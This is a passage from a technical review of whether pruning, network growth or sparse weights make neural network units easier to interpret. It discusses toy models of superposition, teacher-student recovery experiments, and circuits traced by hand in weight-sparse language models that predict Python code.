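In the convolutional networks, map scores stayed level or rose as pruning reduced accuracy. In the transformers, most scores fell along with accuracy, though some kinds of map were more stable. Cassano and colleagues also looked for "sweet spots" where pruning improved both accuracy and the maps. They found one at 15% of weights removed in ResNet18, one at 25.8% in ResNet50, a partial one at 50% in Swin, and none in ViT-B/32. Even if these are real, removing 15% or 25% of the weights barely reduces how much a person would have to read. The pattern for convolutional networks is not settled either, since Cassano and colleagues cite Ghosh and Batmanghelich, who found that relevance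 shifted from objects to the background as they pruned such a network.

None of this is evidence about units. One of the mapping methods, integrated gradients, depends only on how a network's output changes with its input. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get identical maps, even if one has separate units for cars and dogs and the other has units for *c* + *d* and *c* − *d*. Another method, GradCAM, uses the network's internal activations, but it combines all the channels of the last convolutional layer into one map.

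One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The unpruned ResNet50 classifies it as a sturgeon, and the map highlights the fish's body. As pruning continues, the classification changes to chameleon and then to Komodo dragon, while the maps increasingly highlight the scales and a net. This suggests that the pruned network relies more on texture, but the map would look the same whether one unit detected scales or fifty units did so together.

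The scores also assume that a network should rely on the object itself. If a network recognised tench by the anglers who hold them up for the camera, an accurate map would assign relevance to the angler and get a low score, even though the fault would be in the network.

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) examined pruned networks using both attribution maps and CRAFT, a method that breaks a layer's activations into recurring patterns and finds image regions that illustrate each one. Under heavy pruning, distinct patterns merged into mixtures of unlike things, even when the network stayed accurate. According to the paper, this can happen while attribution maps become more concentrated and so look cleaner. The merging would be expected if pruning squeezes concepts together. But the evidence for it comes from visual inspection, and CRAFT's patterns can involve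 many units, so it does not directly contradict Frankle and Bau.

There is little evidence for the second premise when pruning removes individual weights. Two measures, applied to two convolutional networks, showed no general improvement in the units, and one qualitative study found signs of harm. The measures are coarse enough that they could have missed a modest improvement, but they would probably have shown a large one, such as hundreds of new detectors for recognisable things. The premise would need an improvement of roughly that size for a person to be able to read the network unit by unit.

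### Tree-structured networks for text

The evidence on growth looks better at first. Some of it comes from two methods from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that derive a network's connections from patterns in the data instead of starting with a full network.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2018), in *Learning Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks via Tree Skeleton Expansion*, applied their method to sets of documents, using the 10,000 most frequent words as inputs. The method starts a group with the two words whose occurrences are most strongly related, then adds words one at a time until a single hidden cause no longer explains the group about as well as two would. Each group gets one hidden variable. The method then treats these variables as data and groups them in the same way, which produces a tree.

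A strict tree puts each word in only one group, but a word like "apple" belongs with both fruit and computers. Chen and colleagues therefore add connections until each unit receives input from 5% of the units in the layer below. Before training the weights for the task, they also add some fully connected paths to catch weaker patterns.

Li, Chen and Zhang (2018), in *Building Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks using Tree Receptive Fields*, build the network one layer at a time. They link related words into a tree and connect each new unit to one neighbourhood of it. In the first layer on text, a neighbourhood is a central word and every word within six steps. A few extra units receive all the inputs. Each layer learns to restore deliberately corrupted inputs, and the next layer is built on its outputs. Of the two methods, this one is closer to growing a network during training.

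Both papers measure the clarity of a unit by taking the ten words that correlate most strongly with its activation and measuring how close they are in meaning. They compute closeness with word2vec, a model that represents each word as a direction in space. The unit's score is the average closeness over all 45 pairs of words, where 1 would mean identical directions. The table gives the average score for units in the top hidden layer.

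| Documents | Tree skeleton | Tree receptive fields | Dense network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.1632 | 0.1176 | 0.1117 | 0.1000 |
| DBPedia | 0.0609 | 0.0577 | 0.0497 | 0.0553 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.1729 | 0.1754 | 0.1632 | 0.1553 |
| AG's News | 0.0531 | 0.0527 | 0.0595 | 0.0561 |

The largest improvement came from the tree skeleton on Yelp reviews, where it scored 46% above the dense network. Both networks predicted the right one of five ratings about 59.1% of the time, though the tree skeleton had only 1.73 million weights, compared with 5.38 million in the dense network. The tree receptive fields, which rest on much the same idea, improved the Yelp score by only 5%, and on AG's News both methods scored about 11% below the dense network. The papers give no error ranges for these scores, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences are real.

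The pruned networks scored lower than the dense ones on three of the four sets of documents, which fits the results for images. Li and colleagues conclude that retraining after pruning makes hidden units less interpretable. However, they do not report scores for the pruned networks before retraining, so the pruning itself could equally be responsible.

The measure favors units whose top words are near-synonyms, so it can miss units with other clear meanings. For example, a unit that detected unhappy customers might correlate with "refund", "cold" and "waited", but word2vec would not place those words close together. The word lists that Li and colleagues publish vary in coherence. One unit's list has "tasteless", "unseasoned" and "flavorless", which clearly belong together. Another's has the food-related words "vindaloo", "tortas" and "spicey", followed by the unrelated "wink" and "drapes".

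A more serious worry is that the grouping alone might produce the score. Both methods connect their lower units to related words from the start, and a unit that mostly adds up words about food will correlate with words about food, whatever its weights. Neither paper scores the tree-structured network with random weights, or a network with equally few connections in random places, so the Yelp result could reflect the choice of connections, their small number, or what the units learned from the task.

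### Units trained or added one at a time

In *Node-By-Node Greedy Deep Learning for Interpretable Features*, Wu and Magdon-Ismail (2016) argue that units become hard to interpret because they all train at once. Several features can get mixed in one unit, and the other units then learn to compensate. They instead train and freeze one unit at a time, as cascade-correlation does. But they set the number of units in advance, so this is sequential training more than growth.

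Each unit also gets its own share of the training images. In the version that doesn't use the correct answers, the first unit learns to reconstruct all the images as well as it can. The method ranks the images by how badly this goes and gives each later unit one slice of the ranking. In the version that does use them, each unit gets images from a single class. To stop the units from all learning the same thing, the method adds a scaled-down copy of what the earlier units have produced:

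$$O_B = A \cdot O_{1:i-1} + O_i$$

Here $O_i$ is the new unit's contribution, $O_{1:i-1}$ is the earlier units' contribution, and *A* is usually between 0 and 1. Training compares the total, $O_B$, with the target, so the new unit reduces the error most by supplying what the earlier units' contribution lacks. When *A* is zero, each unit is trained independently of the others, and many are likely to be redundant. Accuracy was lowest at this setting.

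Wu and Magdon-Ismail train networks on handwritten digits and show the incoming weights of nine first-layer units as pictures. The pictures from their method look like digits, while those from training a whole layer together look mostly like noise. Test accuracy was 93.1% and 92.3% for the two versions of their method, compared with 93.3% and 93.9% for the corresponding versions of ordinary layer-by-layer training.

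The difference is easy to see in the pictures, but no score measures it, and nine units is a small sample from a layer of 200. The pictures also seem to show the weights before the final stage of training, which adjusts them all together. More importantly, a unit trained only on images of threes is likely to end up looking like a three, so the clarity may come from the way the method divides up the images and have little to do with training the units in sequence. Wu and Magdon-Ismail mention that principal component analysis, which involves no neural network, gives features about as recognisable as theirs.

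The same difficulty affects the prototype units that Liu and colleagues grew by splitting. Training penalises these prototypes for straying from real images. Liu and colleagues compared their method with splitting prototypes at random and with adding randomly initialised ones, and judged by eye that theirs gave the best final set. This favours their way of choosing which unit to split. But all three methods start from one prototype and use the same penalty, so the comparison cannot show whether growing the layer makes its units clearer than training the full set from the start.

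For growth, the second premise has some support, but only for networks designed to make their units clear, using related words, images of one class, or a penalty for straying from real pictures. None of these experiments tests growth that adds a unit only because the error is still too high. The closest thing to evidence for that kind of growth is Fahlman and Lebiere's plot of the two spirals, where only the early units were easy to describe.

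## Removing units and removing connections have different effects on features

The image classifiers stayed accurate after moderate pruning, but their units became no clearer. The experiments could not show why, because nobody knew which features those networks ought to contain. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing small tasks and choosing the features themselves. Experiments on these tasks show how a network can lose a unit and keep nearly all its accuracy, yet become harder to interpret. They also suggest that removing connections has a different effect.

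### Storing features in too few units

The toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues built takes in a list of *n* numbers, passes it through *m* hidden units and tries to reproduce it. Each number stands for a feature. It is zero with probability *S*, which they call the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. At a sparsity of 0.99, each feature is present in about one input out of a hundred. The network computes

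$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here *x* is the list of features, *h* the activations of the hidden units and $x'$ the reproduction. The model uses the same weights *W* to encode the features and to reconstruct them. Column $W_i$ has one entry for each hidden unit and gives the direction in which feature *i* moves the activations. Training minimises the squared differences between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

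Storing an extra feature lowers the error on inputs where that feature is present, but unless its arrow is at right angles to the others, the feature also leaks into their readouts. The leak from feature *j* into the readout of feature *i*, which Elhage and colleagues call interference, equals $W_i \cdot W_j$ times the value of feature *j*. Without the final ReLU, storing an extra feature never lowers the error by more than its interference raises it, so the network stores only the *m* most important features. With the ReLU, a negative leak does no harm when only one feature is present, because the ReLU turns the negative readouts into zeros.

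Suppose a network has three features and three hidden units, with one feature in each unit. Every readout is exact. Someone then removes the third unit and retrains the network. The three arrows can now settle at 120 degrees to each other in the plane of the two remaining units:

$$W_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad W_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad W_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The leak between any two features is −0.5. The table shows what happens if each feature is either 0 or 1 and the biases are zero.

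| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Totals before the ReLU | Readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is exact when only one feature is present. With two present, each reads 0.5, and with all three, the network detects none of them. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so removing a third of the hidden units barely reduces accuracy. But unit 1 now responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them, whereas each unit used to respond to one.

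The alternative is to give up on one feature, keep the other two in units of their own, and always guess the missing feature's average. If each feature is present with probability *p*, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{sharing: } 1.5\,p^2(1+p) \qquad\qquad \text{dropping one feature: } p(1-p)$$

These are equal when *p* is one third. Above that, dropping a feature is better, and the remaining units don't mix features. Below it, sharing is better, and when *p* is 1% its error is about 65 times smaller. So removing a unit adds the least error when *p* is small, which is also when training most favors mixing features in the remaining units.

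Which features share a unit depends on how often they appear together. In the toy models, the network represents features that tend to appear together in perpendicular directions if there is room. Features that seldom appear together can share a unit by pointing in opposite directions. If two features always appear together and there is room for only one, the network stores their average and loses the difference between them.

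### What the example leaves out

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy networks at a fixed size and did not prune them. They also found networks with two hidden units hard to train, so they fit each one several times and kept the best. A pruned network might therefore fail to reach the arrangement with three features 120 degrees apart, and lose the third feature.

A more basic problem is that the hidden units in this model have no ReLU. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the readouts, which depend only on the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. With two units, no rotation separates the features much, because at least one unit always responds to all three features and the other to at least two. But the three-unit network can also be rotated without changing its readouts. Training could just as easily have left all three features mixed in every unit, and then removing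 a unit would not have mixed them any further.

Adding a ReLU to the hidden units removes this freedom, and features then tend to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to store ten features in five units. When the features were common, each unit held one of them. As the features became rarer, more and more units held several. The hidden ReLU has no useful job in this task, though, and the networks avoided it when they could. Elhage and colleagues therefore tried a task that needs it, which is to compute the absolute value of every input:

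$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Each input needs two units, one for positive values and one for negative values, so a network with 40 units can handle 20 inputs without sharing. Given 100 inputs that were usually zero, the networks handled more than 20 by sharing units, with some error. At intermediate sparsity, the units for the most important inputs tended to stay clean, responding to only one input, while others became mixed. Many of the mixed units had a large weight for one input and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would make them look clean, so network dissection, which uses only those activations, could misclassify them.

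The example also assumes that the original network had enough units for all its features. In a network with 400 features and 30 hidden units, Elhage and colleagues found that the number of features per unit depended on how rare the features were and hardly at all on the number of units. Doubling the units doubled the number of features the network learned. So if a network already has too few units for its features, removing some should mainly reduce the number of features it represents, and leave about as many features per unit as before. Large language models may well have too few units for their features.

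### Limiting connections instead

Removing a unit in the three-feature example actually increased the number of connections in use. The table compares four arrangements, counting the weights that store the features. (The readout uses the same weights again.)

| Arrangement | Hidden units | Nonzero weights | Most features in one unit | Most units for one feature | Readouts are exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
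| One feature per unit | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Always |
| The same, rotated | 3 | Up to 9 | 3 | 3 | Always |
| Arrows at 120 degrees | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | With at most one feature present |
| Two features opposite, one alone | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Unless the opposite two coincide |

Suppose a rule allows only three nonzero weights. A network with three units can still get every answer right, but only by giving each feature its own unit. The rule excludes the rotated arrangement, which is equally accurate but much harder to read. Gao and colleagues rely on this effect in their weight-sparse language models, where having few connections makes training less likely to spread one concept over several units.

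With two units, the same rule allows the last arrangement, in which features 1 and 2 set unit 1 to +1 and −1. Each feature uses one unit, but unit 1 still has two meanings. Limiting connections therefore keeps a feature from spreading across several units, but the network also needs enough units to keep several features from sharing one. Based on this example, units should be clearest in a wide network with few connections, and narrowing a network could make its units less clear even if its accuracy barely changes.

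The prediction depends on how the task supplies the features. In the toy model, each feature has its own input, so a unit needs only one connection to detect it. In an image classifier, a unit that detects ears has to combine many inputs. Too strict a limit on connections could prevent such a unit from forming, or force the network to build the feature in several steps through units that mean little on their own.

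Counting connections also misses interference between features. In the 120-degree arrangement, feature 1 lowers the readout of feature 2 by half of feature 1's value, although the two are unrelated in the task. Someone tracing the weights from one feature to another would find this effect and might mistake it for part of the algorithm. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and regard them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the whole model.

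Elhage and colleagues suggest another way to separate features, by changing which resource a network has to economise on. Sharing units between features helps when the number of units is limited. If a network only used computation for active units, it could split a shared unit into one unit per feature without using more computation, except on inputs where the features coincide and sharing causes errors anyway. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) try a similar approach in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. They force the numbers inside a language model through a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. They estimate that training their larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability.

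Theory suggests that many features can share the units of a dense layer. Mack and colleagues cite bounds from Adler and Shavit suggesting that a layer of *d* units can compute with up to about $d^2$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer of 1,000 units, that would be about a million features. A layer that connects *d* units to *d* others has $d^2$ weights, so the maximum is roughly one feature per weight. This fits the idea that connections, more than units, limit how much a layer can do. But the bounds assume the best choice of weights, and trained networks may use far fewer features.

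Nobody can directly measure how much superposition a real network has. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) calls Elhage and colleagues' toy model the standard theoretical model of superposition, and notes that superposition can be measured in that model only because its true features are known.

### Recovering the units of a known network

Teacher-student experiments also let researchers know the right answer in advance. A student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, and researchers can then look for the teacher's hidden units among the student's.

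In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied student networks with fewer units than their teachers. They considered arrangements in which every student unit either copies one teacher unit or averages several. For one type of unit and an idealised teacher, they proved that in the best such arrangement, all but one of the student units copy a different teacher unit each, and the last averages the remaining teacher units. If the teacher has ten units and the student seven, six student units copy one teacher unit each and the seventh averages the other four. In experiments, training led either to this arrangement or to one in which each student unit approximately copied a different teacher unit.

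This outcome is much milder than the one in the three-feature example, where both remaining units became mixed. The inputs probably explain the difference. Şimşek and colleagues drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, so practically every input affects every teacher unit. This means no features are rare, and the toy model predicts little sharing under that condition. Their students also started out narrow, so the result shows which small networks training tends to produce, and pruning a wide network could produce a different one.

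In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) found that a student network with the same number of hidden units as its teacher usually gets stuck before it recovers the teacher perfectly. They trained 20 students with four hidden units to imitate a teacher with four hidden units, and none matched it exactly. Wider students did far better, for much the same reason that Frankle and Carbin's wider networks were better at learning XOR.

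A student that is too wide can match the teacher exactly and still be hard to interpret. Suppose a teacher unit has an outgoing weight of 2. The student may contain two copies of this unit with the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of 5 and −3, which together produce the same output as the original. Removing either copy causes large errors, so both would score as essential on a measure like Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, although one unit would be enough. The student can also contain copies whose outgoing weights add up to zero, such as 4 and −4. Together these contribute nothing, but removing only one of them causes large errors.

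Merging solves this problem where deletion fails. Adding the outgoing weights 5 and −3 gives a single unit with a weight of 2, and the network's outputs do not change. Martinelli and colleagues use this idea as follows:

1. Train several students that are wider than the teacher, typically four times as wide, until they imitate it almost perfectly.
2. Collect the hidden units from all the students and group those with nearly identical incoming weights.
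3. Discard small or loosely aligned groups. A unit that copies the teacher should turn up in most of the students, while surplus units differ from one student to the next.
4. Replace each remaining group with one unit, and finetune the resulting network.

With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 of 150 artificial teachers. In 111 of these cases it also found exactly the right number of units, and in the others it found at most four too many. It also worked for teachers trained on real images. For a teacher with 256 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, the reconstruction had less than 1% too many units and nearly the same incoming weights. The worst case was a teacher trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, whose reconstruction had almost twice as many units as the original.

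Martinelli and colleagues also tried to shrink wide students with three pruning methods: magnitude pruning, lottery ticket pruning and OTOv2, which removes whole units. None produced a student that was as small as the teacher and still imitated it closely. Magnitude and lottery ticket pruning failed to remove whole units. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that gradual shrinking also makes training more likely to get stuck, because the later rounds take place in a small network.

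This comparison supports part of the case for changing a network's size. Extra units during training made it easier to find the right solution, and a smaller network with the right units could be recovered afterwards. But the recovery depended on comparing several independently trained students, which ordinary pruning does not do. The students also had to imitate their teacher almost perfectly, and Martinelli and colleagues say that the computation this takes has limited them to small networks. Recovering a unit also does not explain it, and the 256 units of the digit classifier still had no labels after the experiment.

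Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measured how much of the surplus in a wide student network can be found by pruning. They ranked directions, meaning combined changes to all the weights, by how much each would alter the student's outputs. They then rebuilt the student from only the top-ranked directions and counted how many it needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Until the student was as wide as its teacher, each extra unit, with its 21 weights, added 10.8 directions. Beyond that width, each extra unit added only 1.7, so most of what these units brought was unnecessary for reaching that accuracy.

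Pruning did not detect this. Matveev and colleagues tried magnitude pruning, a version of Optimal Brain Damage and the removal of whole units. With all three, the number of weights that had to be kept grew as the student became wider than the teacher. The surplus was spread over combinations of weights, so it did not show up as a set of weights or units that could be removed. They pruned in one step without retraining, which is a harsh test. Recalculating the output weights afterwards closed much of the gap, as one would expect if many of the surplus units were copies that needed merging. The directions do not help anyone interpret the network, since each one involves every weight.

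The starting weights can determine whether the copies form at all. A ReLU unit's contribution stays the same if its incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses several student units that learn from a single teacher unit and start with identical contributions. If they all divide the scale between incoming and outgoing weights in the same way, they stay identical, and each ends up producing an equal share of the teacher's output. If one has a suitably different balance from the others, it learns to reproduce the teacher's output by itself, and the others' contributions fade toward zero. The second network is trivial to prune and easy to interpret, although both networks start out computing the same function and both learn to match the teacher.

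### Narrow and wide image classifiers

Surplus units also appear in ordinary image classifiers. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish prunable units, which can be removed with little change to the network's outputs, from redundant units, whose activations are combinations of other units' activations. They trained networks at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size. With two exceptions, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units and the number of redundant units. The number of other units grew more slowly.

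Casper and colleagues reasoned that these surplus units might make wide networks harder to interpret, because prunable units need not represent anything useful and redundant ones may mix several features. Superposition suggests that extra units should instead make networks easier to interpret. To compare narrow and wide networks, Casper and colleagues generated an image for each unit that strongly activated it, then summed the differences between neighbouring pixels. They took a lower total, meaning a smoother image, as a sign that the unit was easier to interpret.

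Casper and colleagues examined eight units from each of 16 layers, four in ResNet18 and 12 in Inception-v3. The narrow network had clearly smoother images in five layers, four of which were at or near the end of their networks. The wide network had clearly smoother images in two layers, and the other nine showed no clear difference. When smoothness was measured from the frequencies in each image instead of its pixels, the narrow and wide networks each had clearly smoother images in two layers. Casper and colleagues conclude that width affects interpretability, but that narrow networks are not consistently easier to interpret.

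Smoothness is a weak measure of how meaningful a feature is. An image that strongly activates a unit may show only one of the things the unit responds to, so a unit that detects both cat faces and car fronts could produce a smooth picture of a cat. The comparison also did not hold accuracy constant, and the narrow networks were trained from scratch rather than pruned from wide ones. The narrow networks may have had both fewer surplus units and more features sharing each unit, with a different balance in each layer, and the images are not enough to separate the two effects.

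## Language models trained with most weights at zero

The toy example suggested that units should be clearest in a wide network with few connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of roughly that shape. Their results are the strongest modern evidence for the third premise, that each decision depends on fewer parts.

### Training under a quota

The models follow the general design of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, and learn to predict Python code. Most have eight layers, which pass along a list of 2,048 numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a residual channel. Attention heads can use information from other tokens, while hidden units work on one token at a time. Both read from residual channels and add their results back to them.

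Each training step updates all the weights, as in ordinary training, then keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share kept is the same for every matrix. It starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

A connection can come back after the method has removed it. Training still calculates a slope for every zero weight and gives it an update, and the weight stays if the result ranks among the largest. Suppose a matrix has four weights and a quota of two:

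| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Weight D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| After the update | 0.88 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| After applying the quota | 0.88 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |

Connection C has replaced connection B. This is structural adaptation, because the set of live connections changes during training. It combines pruning with regrowth, but more connections are pruned than regrown because the quota shrinks. Training adds no hidden units, though, so the network's width stays fixed. Gao and colleagues compare wide and narrow models, but they train each one separately. The experiments therefore offer no evidence about growing a network by adding units. They also differ from Zhang's work on vision transformers, which learned their task while dense and were pruned afterwards.

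Hidden units can still stop doing anything useful. To make this less common, the method keeps at least four nonzero weights on each hidden unit and attention channel. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would do this again, because it makes predictions worse and may preserve irrelevant units.

Two other features of the design matter for interpretation. At many points in the network, only the largest quarter of the activations pass through, so the models have mildly sparse activations as well as very sparse weights. The network also has one fully dense part, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers that is large but easy to describe. It adjusts the prediction according to the most recent token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

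A quota avoids having to balance error against a penalty, a problem that had deterred Mozer and Smolensky. Gao and colleagues tried a penalty on the number of nonzero weights in a small language task, but the resulting models made slightly worse predictions than those trained with a quota at every level of sparsity.

### Finding the circuit for one task

Researchers still have to work out which parts of a sparse model handle a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

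They describe the model as nodes joined by edges. A node is a hidden unit, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A hidden unit that reads from one residual channel and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

The search gives every node a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it does not:

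$$x_i' = m_i\, x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's normal activation and $\bar{x}_i$ its average over the training data, so switching a node off means mean ablation. The search then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task and $\lambda$ is the charge for each node. The model's own weights do not change. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch directly, because a jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope. Each switch therefore depends on an adjustable number and is on when that number is positive. When the search calculates slopes, it uses those of a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the jump.

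The same switches apply to every token of every example, so the result is a circuit for the whole task. This is a stricter requirement than that of many other methods, which find a separate explanation for each prompt. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, at which the circuit typically gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches with different settings for each combination of model and task. At every target, the search found far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the task and keeping the top ones.

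The circuits often had the wrong level of confidence in their answers, so the method rescales and shifts their final outputs. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

### How much smaller the circuits are

In their main comparison, Gao and colleagues used a sparse model and a dense model that predict Python code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. These circuits were also necessary, since removing a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact made the model much worse at the task.

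Their main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, so part of the 16-fold reduction follows automatically from giving each unit fewer connections. Ten hidden units that all read from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, but only 20 if each unit has two connections, even though the number of nodes is the same. A circuit with fewer edges is still easier to trace, but one with 16 times fewer edges does not necessarily use 16 times fewer units. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks. However, Drori cautioned that these circuits may misrepresent what the full model does.

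The tasks and the training data were also favourable. Each task allows only two answers and involves a simple rule. Of the 35 billion tokens of training data, 10 billion were code that OpenAI's language models had written to be especially simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues hoped the simpler code would make circuits easier to find in small models, but did not test how much it helped.

### A circuit that closes strings

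Small circuits are useful only if a person can understand them. Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three are not representative of the 20.

All three depend on attention. In an attention head, every earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. If each token *t* has a single key $k_t$ and a single value $v_t$, and the query is *q*, the head computes

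$$a_t = \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t a_t v_t$$

The number $a_t$ is the share of attention that token *t* gets, and the output is an average of the values, weighted by those shares.

The string-closing circuit has to output a single quotation mark if the string began with one, and a double mark if it began with a double. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) breaks it down into four steps:

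1. A single opening mark activates one residual channel, and a double mark activates another.
2. Two hidden units in the first layer combine these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the final token is a constant positive number, so most of the attention goes to the opening mark, and the head copies its type to the final token.
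4. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

For example, suppose the query is 5, the key is 1 at the opening mark, and the key and value are 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^5/(e^5 + 9)$, or 94%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and fits in one diagram. It is as easy to follow as the pruned networks from which Lu and colleagues extracted rules, although it is a small part of a model that does many other things.

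The explanation is less complete for what the circuit's components do outside this task. The main components are the two hidden units, a channel for queries and keys, and a channel for values. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine. Someone who found these components without knowing the task would have 32 other connections to explain. Gao and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic that a person could understand the circuit without examples of the task.

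They also checked whether the nodes mean the same thing in ordinary code, and some do. The node that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but they chose it as an especially clear example. Describing the query as constant is also a simplification. On ordinary code, fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by about 18% as much as removing it altogether, so its variation has a small effect that the description leaves out.

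### A circuit that counts brackets

The second circuit is more complicated, and its explanation passed a more interesting test. The model has to close a list with one bracket if the list is flat, and with two if it contains other lists. It does this in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates three residual channels, and an attention head in an early layer combines them into one value that detects opening brackets.
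2. The query in that head is almost zero, so every token gets nearly the same share of attention. The output is the average of the detector over all the tokens so far, and the model uses this average as a measure of depth.
3. A second head uses the depth as its query. It also has a sink, a constant that competes with the tokens for attention. At low depth the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. At high depth the attention shifts to the tokens, and the head signals that the list is nested.

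An average is a strange way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the model treats any average above 0.15 as a sign of nesting.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
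| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of mistake, then found both in the full model. The circuit measures nesting depth with an average. As nested lists got longer, this average shrank and the model began to close them with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched bracket in a comment could make it close a flat list with two brackets instead of one. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar average.

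This is better evidence than showing that the circuit works on the examples used to find it, because the explanation predicted the whole model's surprising errors on inputs unlike those examples. People who want readable networks hope for discoveries like this, since an accuracy score on short lists would not have revealed the problem.

The simple account leaves out that Gao and colleagues removed some components by hand, after checking that they seemed redundant, and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition. The table compares the three circuits, including one that tracks whether a variable holds text or a set.

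| Circuit | Main components | Edges from these to the rest of the model | Could someone trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 hidden units, 2 attention channels | 41 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for components left out | Probably not |
| Tracking a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 | Perhaps not |

The last column gives Gao and colleagues' judgements. In the third circuit, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues regard this as a partial explanation.

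### The effects of width and sparsity

Changing the width of the model, the number of nonzero weights or the length of training has different effects:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More weights at zero, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training data | Better | Usually larger |

The second row fits what the three-feature example suggested about units and connections. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has more ways to arrange them. This is some evidence against the idea that removing units makes a network readable, since adding units helped and the simplification came from removing connections.

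Sparsity does not improve every measure of simplicity. Gao and colleagues also tested whether a node's exact activation matters or only whether it is high or low, by replacing each activation in a circuit with one of two fixed values and measuring the loss. The results were noisy, but the replacement generally did less harm to circuits in models with more nonzero weights, even though those circuits were larger. Some nodes need more than two values, such as one in the bracket circuit that has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

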